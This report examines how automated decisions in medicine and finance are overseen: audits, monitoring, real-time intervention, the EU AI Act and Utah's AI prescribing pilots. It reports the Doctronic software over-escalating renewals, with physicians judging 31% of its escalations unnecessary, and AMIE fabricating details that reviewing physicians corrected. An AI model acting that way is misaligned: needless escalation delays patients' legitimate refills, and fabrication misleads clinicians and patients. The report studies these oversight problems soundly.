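# Overseeing autonomous AI decisions in medicine and finance: audits, continuous monitoring and real-time intervention

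## Three ways to oversee a machine's decision

Overseeing automated decisions means finding, limiting and correcting the errors software makes when it decides about patients, customers or transactions. In medicine, such software renews prescriptions, sorts chest X-rays and sets insulin doses. In finance, it grants or refuses loans, blocks payments and places trades. People can oversee it by examining its decisions afterwards, by watching how the system behaves while it runs, or by stopping a decision before it takes full effect. These methods need different information and different amounts of time, so one that suits a loan refusal may be useless for a trade completed in milliseconds.

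### What makes a decision autonomous

A decision is autonomous if it takes effect without a person approving that individual case. If a hospital's software files a scan as normal without anyone looking at it first, the software has decided that case autonomously, even if a committee chose the software and a physician answers for its use. The software need not involve AI. A fixed rule that declines every card payment above a certain amount also makes autonomous decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, likewise counts rule-based programs as automated decision-making (*TechDispatch #2/2025*, 2025).

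The definition is harder to apply when a person signs off every case without really judging it. The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. It gives the example of a tool that Durham Constabulary in England introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the score. The EDPS recommends that organisations in this position presume automation and oversee the system as if it operated alone. The underlying problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence or to stop looking for errors. Researchers have measured this bias in experiments with doctors.

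### Audit, monitoring and intervention

A retrospective audit examines all decisions, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect. A senior radiologist might re-read some of last month's head scans that software marked as free of bleeding. A bank's reviewers might check a sample of refused loan applications against the lending policy.

Continuous monitoring tracks a system's inputs, outputs and results while it runs, so that staff can notice changes. In a hospital, a safety officer could follow the share of scans that the software flags each week. If that share halves while the patients stay much the same, something has gone wrong, perhaps because the hospital changed scanners. A card issuer could track the share of payments that its fraud model blocks each hour and the number of customers who complain. Control charts, a statistical tool, help staff distinguish real changes from chance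 variation. Often the change is drift, a shift over time in the data, or in how the data relate to outcomes, that makes a model less accurate. Because monitoring uses aggregate data, it can show that a model has deteriorated without showing which patient's scan it misread.

Real-time intervention stops, delays or changes a decision before its effect is complete. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report before the treating doctor acts on it intervenes in this sense, and so does a bank that holds a transfer while an employee telephones the customer. A machine can also intervene, as when an infusion pump refuses a dose above a programmed maximum. Both fields use several forms of it:

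- Review before release: a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. A system under this rule no longer makes autonomous decisions, at least on paper.
- Escalation: the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it.
- Override: a person replaces the system's decision with another.
- Hard block: an automatic limit that the user cannot dismiss.
- Soft warning: an alert that the user can dismiss and continue.
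- Kill switch: a control that halts all activity of a system at once, familiar from trading firms.

### Four moments in the life of a decision

Which of these methods can work depends largely on when four events happen: the software makes the decision, the decision takes effect, the harm from a wrong decision becomes irreversible, and somebody learns the ground truth (the later or independent finding that shows whether the decision was right). The time between these events varies greatly with the kind of decision.

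| Wrong decision | Takes effect | Harm becomes irreversible | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks a head scan with a bleed as normal | When staff turn to other patients first | When the untreated bleed damages the brain, possibly within hours | A second reading or a repeat scan |
| A lender's model refuses a sound borrower | When the applicant receives the refusal | When the applicant loses the house or takes a dearer loan, often within weeks | Usually never |
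| A bank's model lets a fraudulent transfer through | When the money leaves the account | When the thief moves the money out of reach | The customer's complaint |

Intervention works only if detecting an error and responding to it take less time than the error takes to cause irreversible harm. Suppose a thief can withdraw stolen money forty minutes after the transfer. If an alarm sounds after five minutes and an analyst acts within another twenty, the bank has at least fifteen minutes to spare. If the analyst has a queue and reaches the case after fifty minutes, the money is gone even though the alarm was correct. The bank can pay for faster detection or hire more analysts. It can also give itself more time by holding suspicious transfers for a day or arranging with other banks to reverse them. Manheim and Homewood (2025) make the same point in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, noting that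 banks catch some fraud in real time and find some afterwards, still early enough to undo the transaction.

Some systems act too fast for a person to supervise in real time. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which no human could check cycle by cycle. Engineers have to set its limits in advance, which works only where they can specify what the system may do. Infusion pumps also have preset limits on dose and flow rate, but staff still watch the pump, and miscommunication or alert fatigue can still make these safeguards fail.

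An audit can take place long after a decision, but it needs ground truth to judge whether the decision was right. A lender learns over months or years whether the borrowers it accepted repay. It never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An auditor can therefore check a refusal against the bank's own policy and compare how the model treats different groups, but has no outcome to judge the refusal by. Continuous monitoring can track inputs and outputs immediately, though it also has to wait for ground truth to measure accuracy.

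### How many cases an audit must review

Auditors need large samples to detect rare errors reliably. If a system errs in a fraction p of its cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who finds no errors can calculate the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. A clean sample of 300 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%.

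The same equation gives the sample size that an auditor needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 1 in 100, an auditor has to review 299 cases and find no errors. The number rises to 2,995 for a rate of 1 in 1,000, and to nearly 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. At five minutes a case, reviewing 3,000 cases takes an expert 250 hours. Even if the expert finds no errors, a system that makes a million decisions a year could still get up to 1,000 of them wrong.

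These figures assume that the auditor draws cases at random and recognises every error. A reviewer who misses half the errors needs about 6,000 cases instead of 3,000. A random sample can also miss errors that affect small groups. If 2% of patients have an unusual anatomy, a sample of 3,000 contains about 60 of them. If the software misreads 1 in 100 such patients, the audit has a 55% chance of finding no error among them. To check that group reliably, an auditor has to sample it separately.

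### Layers of oversight, and the word "control"

Most organisations will need more than one method and must decide who carries out each. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for this, developed from a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity, so somebody must hold the role and be trained for it. Under the framework, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

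The framework by Gaube and colleagues has at least three layers. People in the real-time layer halt, modify or override single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects one patient's report. Those in the systemic layer look at behaviour over many cases and change the system or the work around it, for instance by retraining a model that has drifted. Those in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties; the framework's example is a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining. The layers do not correspond exactly to audit, monitoring and intervention. Systemic and compliance staff would both use audits and monitoring, and although the framework describes compliance officers as monitoring in real time, ordering a retraining is slower than correcting a report.

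The layers allow a single error to inform later decisions about the system. In the paper's example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans, a radiologist overrides a false result and reports the pattern. A clinical safety officer then reviews the trend, a governance committee limits the software to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and informs the vendor. Each of these people needs usable information and the authority, skill and practical means to act on it. Gaube and colleagues tested their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. These tests examined whether the template is usable but did not measure how much harm the layers prevent. Gaube and colleagues also acknowledge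 that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which several AI agents interact, and that such systems might need limits built in before deployment.

Manheim and Homewood use "oversight" more narrowly. They call measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failure "control". "Oversight" happens after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and it serves to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid the next one. By these definitions, a pump's dose limit and a bank's hold on a payment are control, while a retrospective audit is oversight. An alert about unusual behaviour is also oversight, and it prevents harm only if the person who receives it has a control to use. The distinction depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. In their example of a factory line with a human quality inspector, one can describe the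 inspector as overseeing the machine, or describe the two together as one controlled process.

The difference in vocabulary has practical consequences. A regulator that asks for "oversight" may receive audit reports when it wanted a brake.

### Why a person is not enough

The EDPS considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential, because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect. It also warns that adding a human does not by itself produce better outcomes, and that organisations should not use the human to deflect accountability for what the system decides. Operators may lack the authority to override the system, feel unqualified to challenge it, or fear the consequences if they overrule it and it later proves right. They also cannot count on the system to escalate difficult cases, because it often cannot detect when a case exceeds its competence, and high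 uncertainty triggers a handover only if a designer has built one in.

Workload is a large part of this. A reviewer who must release 300 cases in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, with no breaks. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs, and to well-documented evidence that people struggle to stay alert when they watch passively for long periods. This can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for harm they have no means to prevent. Manheim and Homewood therefore put the burden of proof on the developer or deployer, who should have to show, for each risk, why the chosen method is sufficient given how fast failures occur, how severe they are and how easily someone can detect them, rather than just state that there is a human in the loop.

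### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law requires providers to design AI systems that it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state through a "stop" button or similar procedure. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risk, level of autonomy and context of use.

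Article 14 requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems, and it does not require review of medical or credit decisions before release. A lender can therefore let software decide individual applications and still comply with this article if its staff can monitor the system and intervene. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticise the rule on automation bias because it puts the duty mainly on providers and so deals poorly with design and working context as causes of the bias.

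AI used in credit and health can count as high-risk under two annexes of the Act. Annex III, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for healthcare services, and systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The reprint in Statewatch's *Annex I* also lists systems that classify emergency calls. According to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, credit scoring is included because a score determines access to housing, electricity and telecommunications, and because scoring may perpetuate discrimination. Software that detects financial fraud is exempt, and anti-money-laundering systems are ordinarily excluded too, according to the law firm William Fry's guide *High risk AI in financial services*. Most medical AI falls under Annex I of the Act, which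 covers AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, if the product requires third-party assessment under laws such as the medical device regulations.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* because technical standards and national authorities were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products, which include medical devices. For medical devices, the Commission may also limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where device law already gives equivalent protection.

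Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A private bank that puts a credit model into service in November 2027 can therefore keep using it outside Article 14 as long as the design does not change significantly.

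## Utah's AI prescribing pilots

American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah has waived part of that law for a few companies so that their software can renew prescriptions and, in one case, write new ones. Utah agrees oversight duties with each company separately, whereas the EU set them for whole classes of systems. It plans to withdraw the human reviewers in stages. The first pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a startup whose chatbot renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. As of August 2026, a physician still had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

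### One renewal, step by step

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed under that title in October 2025, sets out the terms. A patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification company, which also stops people from opening several accounts to collect extra refills. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software reads the drug and dose and compares the name on the label with the verified identity. If it cannot match them, the process ends and the patient receives an email address for technical support.

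Next, the system queries Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions. If the record shows a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the chatbot asks what the drug is for, how the patient takes it, whether it works and whether it causes side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that were due. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. A patient on amlodipine for high blood pressure who reports no changes would normally get the renewal. If she says her ankles have begun to swell, a known side effect, the system should pass her to a physician.

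The patient can also ask for a physician at any time. The pharmacist sees a label identifying the renewal as AI-generated and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

The software may only renew prescriptions for drugs on a list of about 190, which includes cholesterol pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and anticoagulants. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Laboratory tests still matter for some drugs on the list. The *Policy Memorandum* notes that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and proposes that patients on the anticoagulants apixaban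 and rivaroxaban have current laboratory values on file.

### What the state waived

Software that authorises a prescription would ordinarily break Utah's rules against practising without a licence. Under the agreement, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce those rules against Doctronic for renewals within the pilot. The agreement also relaxes some telehealth rules, including the duty to give each patient access to a medical record of the service. It protects the physician named on a renewal from discipline, provided they act only as the named prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, a prescription could therefore name a physician who had never seen the case.

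Federal law, privacy law and patients' right to sue remain in force. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can end the agreement at any time for any reason. To decide when to do so, it relies largely on monthly reports from the company that list the numbers of approvals and denials, rates of agreement with physicians, complaints and a random selection of cases. The agreement runs for 12 months from signature and can be extended once by up to 12 more, so the pilot needed that extension to continue past late October 2026.

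### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces physician review in three steps:

- Phase one: for the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy.
- Phase two: for the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals directly and physicians review every decision afterwards.
- Phase three: physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system.

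Alongside the physicians, a second language model checks every conversation for answers that depart from medical guidelines, and automated alerts flag dangerous drug interactions. The second model can check far more cases than a physician could, but it reads the same conversation as the first, so if a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, neither model has that information. The agreement sets no accuracy standard for this automated check.

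The agreement also sets no numerical threshold for moving from one phase to the next. It lists what Doctronic must measure, such as the approval rate and the rate of agreement with physicians, but not the values that would justify less review. State officials later wrote that the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, but did not quantify it.

Press accounts describe the phases differently. Becker's Hospital Review, drawing on a Politico report, wrote that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the same figure, followed by random sampling of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the 10% sample in phase two. A total of 250 patients spread over 190 drugs would be little more than one patient per drug. The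 state's drug list has at least nine class headings, so 250 prescriptions for each would mean at least 2,250 reviews.

The signed agreement is the better guide to the pilot's phases, because the parties can change its terms only in writing and the state's later accounts don't indicate that the phases changed. In April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) described phase two as clinician review soon after each prescription and phase three as random sampling, which matches the agreement. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but in August Fierce Healthcare still placed the pilot in phase one.

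### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reported that at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases where the software recommended it. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of these escalations too cautious.

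Out of every 100 requests, the software recommended 72 renewals. The first physician accepted about 65 of these and questioned six or seven. About two remained in dispute after the second opinion. Of the 28 escalations, physicians considered about 19 justified and nine unnecessary.

These figures suggest that the software is somewhat useful for sorting requests. If the nine unnecessary escalations were all suitable for renewal, physicians would have accepted about 74 of the 100 requests on the information available. A program that approved every request would then have agreed with them about 74% of the time, compared with 91% for Doctronic's recommendations. Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small.

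The office called the overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning would help patients who now wait unnecessarily for a physician, but it would weaken the existing evidence, because the 91% applies to the software before the change. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has raised a similar concern about "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly alters a tool after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

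About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between the software and physicians as minor to moderate at most. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, but the office judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. These results come from the software working with a reviewing physician, so they don't show how safe it would be alone. The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

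### What agreement with physicians measures

An agreement rate measures how often a physician accepts the software's recommendation given the information the software collected, not how often patients are harmed. If the chatbot fails to ask about black stools in a patient on an anticoagulant, the reviewer may approve the renewal without knowing that the patient is bleeding, and this mistake would count as agreement. To find such errors, someone would have to contact patients, examine their full medical records or track hospital admissions.

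The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and Doctronic wants to reach the next phase. They could also be subject to automation bias. One remedy would be to have physicians judge some cases before they see the software's answer.

The 97% agreement rate may be too high because second reviewers examined only the cases in which the first reviewer had not accepted the renewal. Their reviews could raise the rate but not lower it. If they had also re-examined the 91% that the first reviewer accepted, they would probably have questioned some of those.

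*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that the reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. This is a fair comparison, since no system can match every physician when physicians disagree. But equal agreement rates can hide very different errors. Two physicians may disagree over whether a patient needs another blood pressure reading, while a program with the same agreement rate may occasionally miss a dangerous drug interaction.

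Doctronic's earlier evidence has similar limits. Its proposal to the state cites a company study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while a renewal depends more on what has changed since a physician last saw the patient, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

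An independent evaluation could address some of these weaknesses. The state has commissioned one and lists outside validation of the reported data among its improvements to the pilot. Fierce Healthcare reported in August that the state had started the review, but the article gave no findings.

### What the sampling can detect

Even perfect reviewers would learn little about rare errors from phase one. By the formula given earlier, if they found no errors in 250 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they also found none in the 1,000 cases of phase two, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%, or roughly one error in 400 renewals. That rate would be far more worrying for an anticoagulant than for an antihistamine. The agreement does not require a minimum number of reviews for either.

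Phase three would detect rare errors slowly. Suppose the software handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000. A monthly 10% sample would contain 100 cases and have about a 10% chance of including an error, while a 5% sample would have about half that chance. Over a year of 10% samples, reviewers would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one error, but the software would have made about 12 by then. Monthly review may also come too late for the patient, who could finish a 30-day supply before anyone examines the decision.

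A larger sample would help, as would reviewing a larger share of renewals for the riskiest drugs, but the obstacle is cost. If a physician costs $120 an hour and spends three minutes on each renewal, reviewing them all would cost $6 per renewal, more than the $4 the patient pays. Reviewing 10% would cost an average of 60 cents per renewal. With these illustrative figures, a company would have a financial reason to leave phase one, so a regulator should decide in advance the conditions for leaving it.

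### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension on 20 April. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also objected that a refill is an occasion to reassess the patient, and that without reassessment people may stay on an outdated or poorly suited treatment for months or years. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash, when someone has to judge whether the drug is responsible.

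The state refused the next day. Officials said that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch, that the software checks for side effects and interactions, and that a physician was reviewing every renewal. They added that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting, contrary to the rules for such recommendations. They invited the board to examine the pilot's data and future proposals.

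The reply defended phase one, and the harder objection is about what comes after it. Review before release gives patients considerable protection, but only until the system moves past that phase. The American College of Physicians (2026) focused on this transition in a June letter to the board. It argued that agreement rates alone do not establish that the software can safely work independently, and that the renewals on which physicians wanted more information showed why physicians were still needed. The college urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed them to be safe, effective and equitable. It wanted evaluators to check for missed problems, medication errors, wrong denials and worse results in underserved groups.

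In its May memorandum, the state accepted part of the criticism. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but a full medical record may also include kidney test results, blood pressure readings, a new pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The office acknowledged that such information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

The office nevertheless decided not to require access to the full record. Patients can often get refills elsewhere without it. Pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills based on dispensing history, and telehealth clinicians renew prescriptions for patients they have never met. A strict rule would also exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment,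 and ask for a reason if they decline. It also noted that not taking prescribed medicines is dangerous, citing an estimate of 125,000 associated deaths a year in the United States.

The comparison with existing practice is reasonable, though the office concedes in its memorandum that a pharmacist often knows the patient and speaks to them face to face. Its argument that compulsory records would add little safety is weaker, because it relies partly on physicians reviewing every renewal in phase one. That reason no longer applies in phase two, so the office would have to reconsider the case for requiring records before the transition.

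The office proposed changes for the riskiest drugs. It would remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the software would ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, recently started painkillers and planned procedures, and send any positive answer to a physician. Patients on these three drugs would also need a physician visit at about 90 days and twice a year thereafter. The office proposed further limits for corticosteroids and the diuretic chlorthalidone. State slides later reported that one drug had been removed from the list, while HealthDay (2026) reported two.

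Doctronic and the office also disagreed about liability. The company's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the company to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for claims about renewals. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but Mello told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts had not yet decided whether such a company has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor.

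### The FDA's position

States license medical professionals, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. An AI that prescribes could fall under both state and FDA authority. Doctronic's executives regard their product as part of medical practice and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought FDA permission. Some experts believe the software needs it.

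In January 2026, the FDA declined to comment and called the matter outside its purview. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the agency, told Politico that the FDA might defer to the state or later require the technology to comply with federal rules. Utah's waiver cannot prevent such a requirement because it covers only state enforcement, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). While the FDA stays out, the safety case rests mainly on the state's phases and the data the companies collect in them.

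### Nolla and the pilots of October 2026

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced agreements with three more companies. One of them, Nolla Health, is allowed to issue first-time prescriptions as well as renewals, so its software can select a treatment that no clinician has chosen for the patient before. The pilot covers mild to moderate acne and eight topical medicines. Patients photograph their faces from five angles and enter their medical history. The software scores the severity of the acne, then chooses a drug based on that score and the patient's health details.

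Nolla began offering prescriptions the same day. According to HealthDay, a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are released. For the next 400, the software sends prescriptions itself and a physician checks them weekly. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% each month. Holland & Knight adds that two physicians review each prescription in the first phase. Nolla met with the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

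| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals, about 190 drugs | New prescriptions and renewals, eight topical acne drugs |
| Review before release | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review of every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Later sampling | 5–10% monthly | At least 10% monthly |
| Condition for less review | No numerical threshold in the agreement | 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

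Hard stops here are conditions that make a patient unsuitable for a drug and require immediate escalation. Testing for them separately is better than relying on an overall agreement rate, which could hide a dangerous mistake among many easy cases, but the samples are still small. If five of the first 100 patients have such a condition, software that recognises only 80% of them would still catch all five about a third of the time. A system whose true agreement rate is 93% would also have about a 29% chance of meeting the 95% threshold on 100 prescriptions.

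The low risk of the drugs makes this uncertainty easier to accept. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients can see for themselves. Weekly review would often catch a bad choice before it did lasting damage. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects more broadly that AI should not practise medicine on its own, and he doubts that it can meet the standards expected of human doctors.

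August AI's pilot is closer to Doctronic's. Its software may renew non-controlled maintenance drugs for stable adults after checking Surescripts and screening for interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidality. The third company, Expect Fitness, uses AI to draft pelvic floor exercise plans, which physical therapists review at first. Both companies need regulators' written approval before reducing human oversight.

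*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists a pilot by Legion and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have agreed to take part. State officials have asked the medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is recruiting outside clinicians for the same work through its *Call for Reviewers* (2026).

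## Experiments with doctors who supervise an AI

In experiments, researchers choose cases with known answers or plant errors themselves, so they can count the mistakes that reviewing doctors miss. Utah's agreement rates could not show this. Trials suggest that doctors struggle both to correct an AI's wrong outputs and to leave its right ones alone, even when they have been trained in how AI fails.

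### Physicians reviewing AMIE's notes

AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a Google system that interviews patients by text and proposes diagnoses. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version that is not allowed to give patients individual medical advice. One AI agent asks the questions. A second checks each of the first agent's messages before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or recommendation.

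After the interview, AMIE writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician, who does not have to be present during the interview, later reads these beside the full transcript and edits them. The physician then releases the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios with known diagnoses. They went through each scenario once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The two human groups had 20 members each and, like AMIE, were not allowed to give advice. Twenty other physicians, with more experience, reviewed the notes without knowing whether AMIE or a person had conducted the interview. Another 19 physicians rated the results before and after editing.

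| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, by automated rating | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer released the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Editing improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |

AMIE produced the best drafts, but the reviewers' edits improved its diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. In 43.3% of cases, the raters also judged that the reviewers had not edited the patient message appropriately.

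Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. The reviewers had no special training for the task, and some of their edits served purposes such as billing, which the raters may have weighed differently. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the pattern, since an unusually good draft has more room to get worse than to improve. The reviewers did consistently correct details that AMIE had fabricated or recalled incorrectly, and their edits improved its follow-up plans.

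Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing AMIE's work than they would on a full text consultation. But the consultation times come from an earlier study, and typing to a patient is slower than talking, so the saving over an ordinary appointment could be smaller. Live supervision constrains physicians' schedules more. At the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every chatbot reply within 15 minutes, according to Vedadi and colleagues.

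The trial has other limits. Actors follow a script and can't develop a new symptom, and a text conversation leaves out much of what a doctor notices in person. The human clinicians were unused to interviewing patients without advising them, so their scores probably understate their ability. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs its authors.

Google has since tried AMIE on real patients at a clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, as Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) describe in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*. This time AMIE could discuss possible diagnoses with patients while a person supervised in real time. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that the supervisors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. This result is encouraging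 about AMIE but is little evidence of how well the supervisors would handle an emergency, since the study reported no emergencies. Google is also planning a nationwide randomised study with the healthcare provider Included Health, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

### When review makes results worse

A simple condition shows how competent reviewers can lower the quality of a good system's work. Suppose the system errs in a share p of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of those errors and spoils a share f of the correct outputs. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

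p × c > (1 − p) × f

The more accurate a system is, the fewer of its correct outputs a reviewer can make wrong before review adds more errors than it removes. If the system errs in 20% of cases and the reviewer corrects half of these errors, review helps as long as the reviewer makes fewer than 12.5% of the correct outputs wrong. If the system errs in only 0.5% of cases and the reviewer still corrects half of the errors, that limit falls to about 1 correct output in 400.

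The condition counts all errors equally, but some medical errors do more harm than others. A reviewer who orders 20 unnecessary blood tests but catches one heart attack has added errors by this count, but has probably done some good.

### Doctors with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers in Pakistan planted errors in AI recommendations to test how well doctors catch them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received these unchanged, while the other half received a version with errors inserted into three of the six recommendations.

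Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had received. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, against 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

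These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, scores on those fell by about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial had no group working without AI, so the drop reflects both the flawed advice misleading some doctors and the loss of the correct advice that helped the other group. An experiment with 223 healthcare professionals gives better evidence that wrong advice is itself harmful. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that incorrect AI recommendations made the participants much less accurate than they were with no recommendations.

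Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

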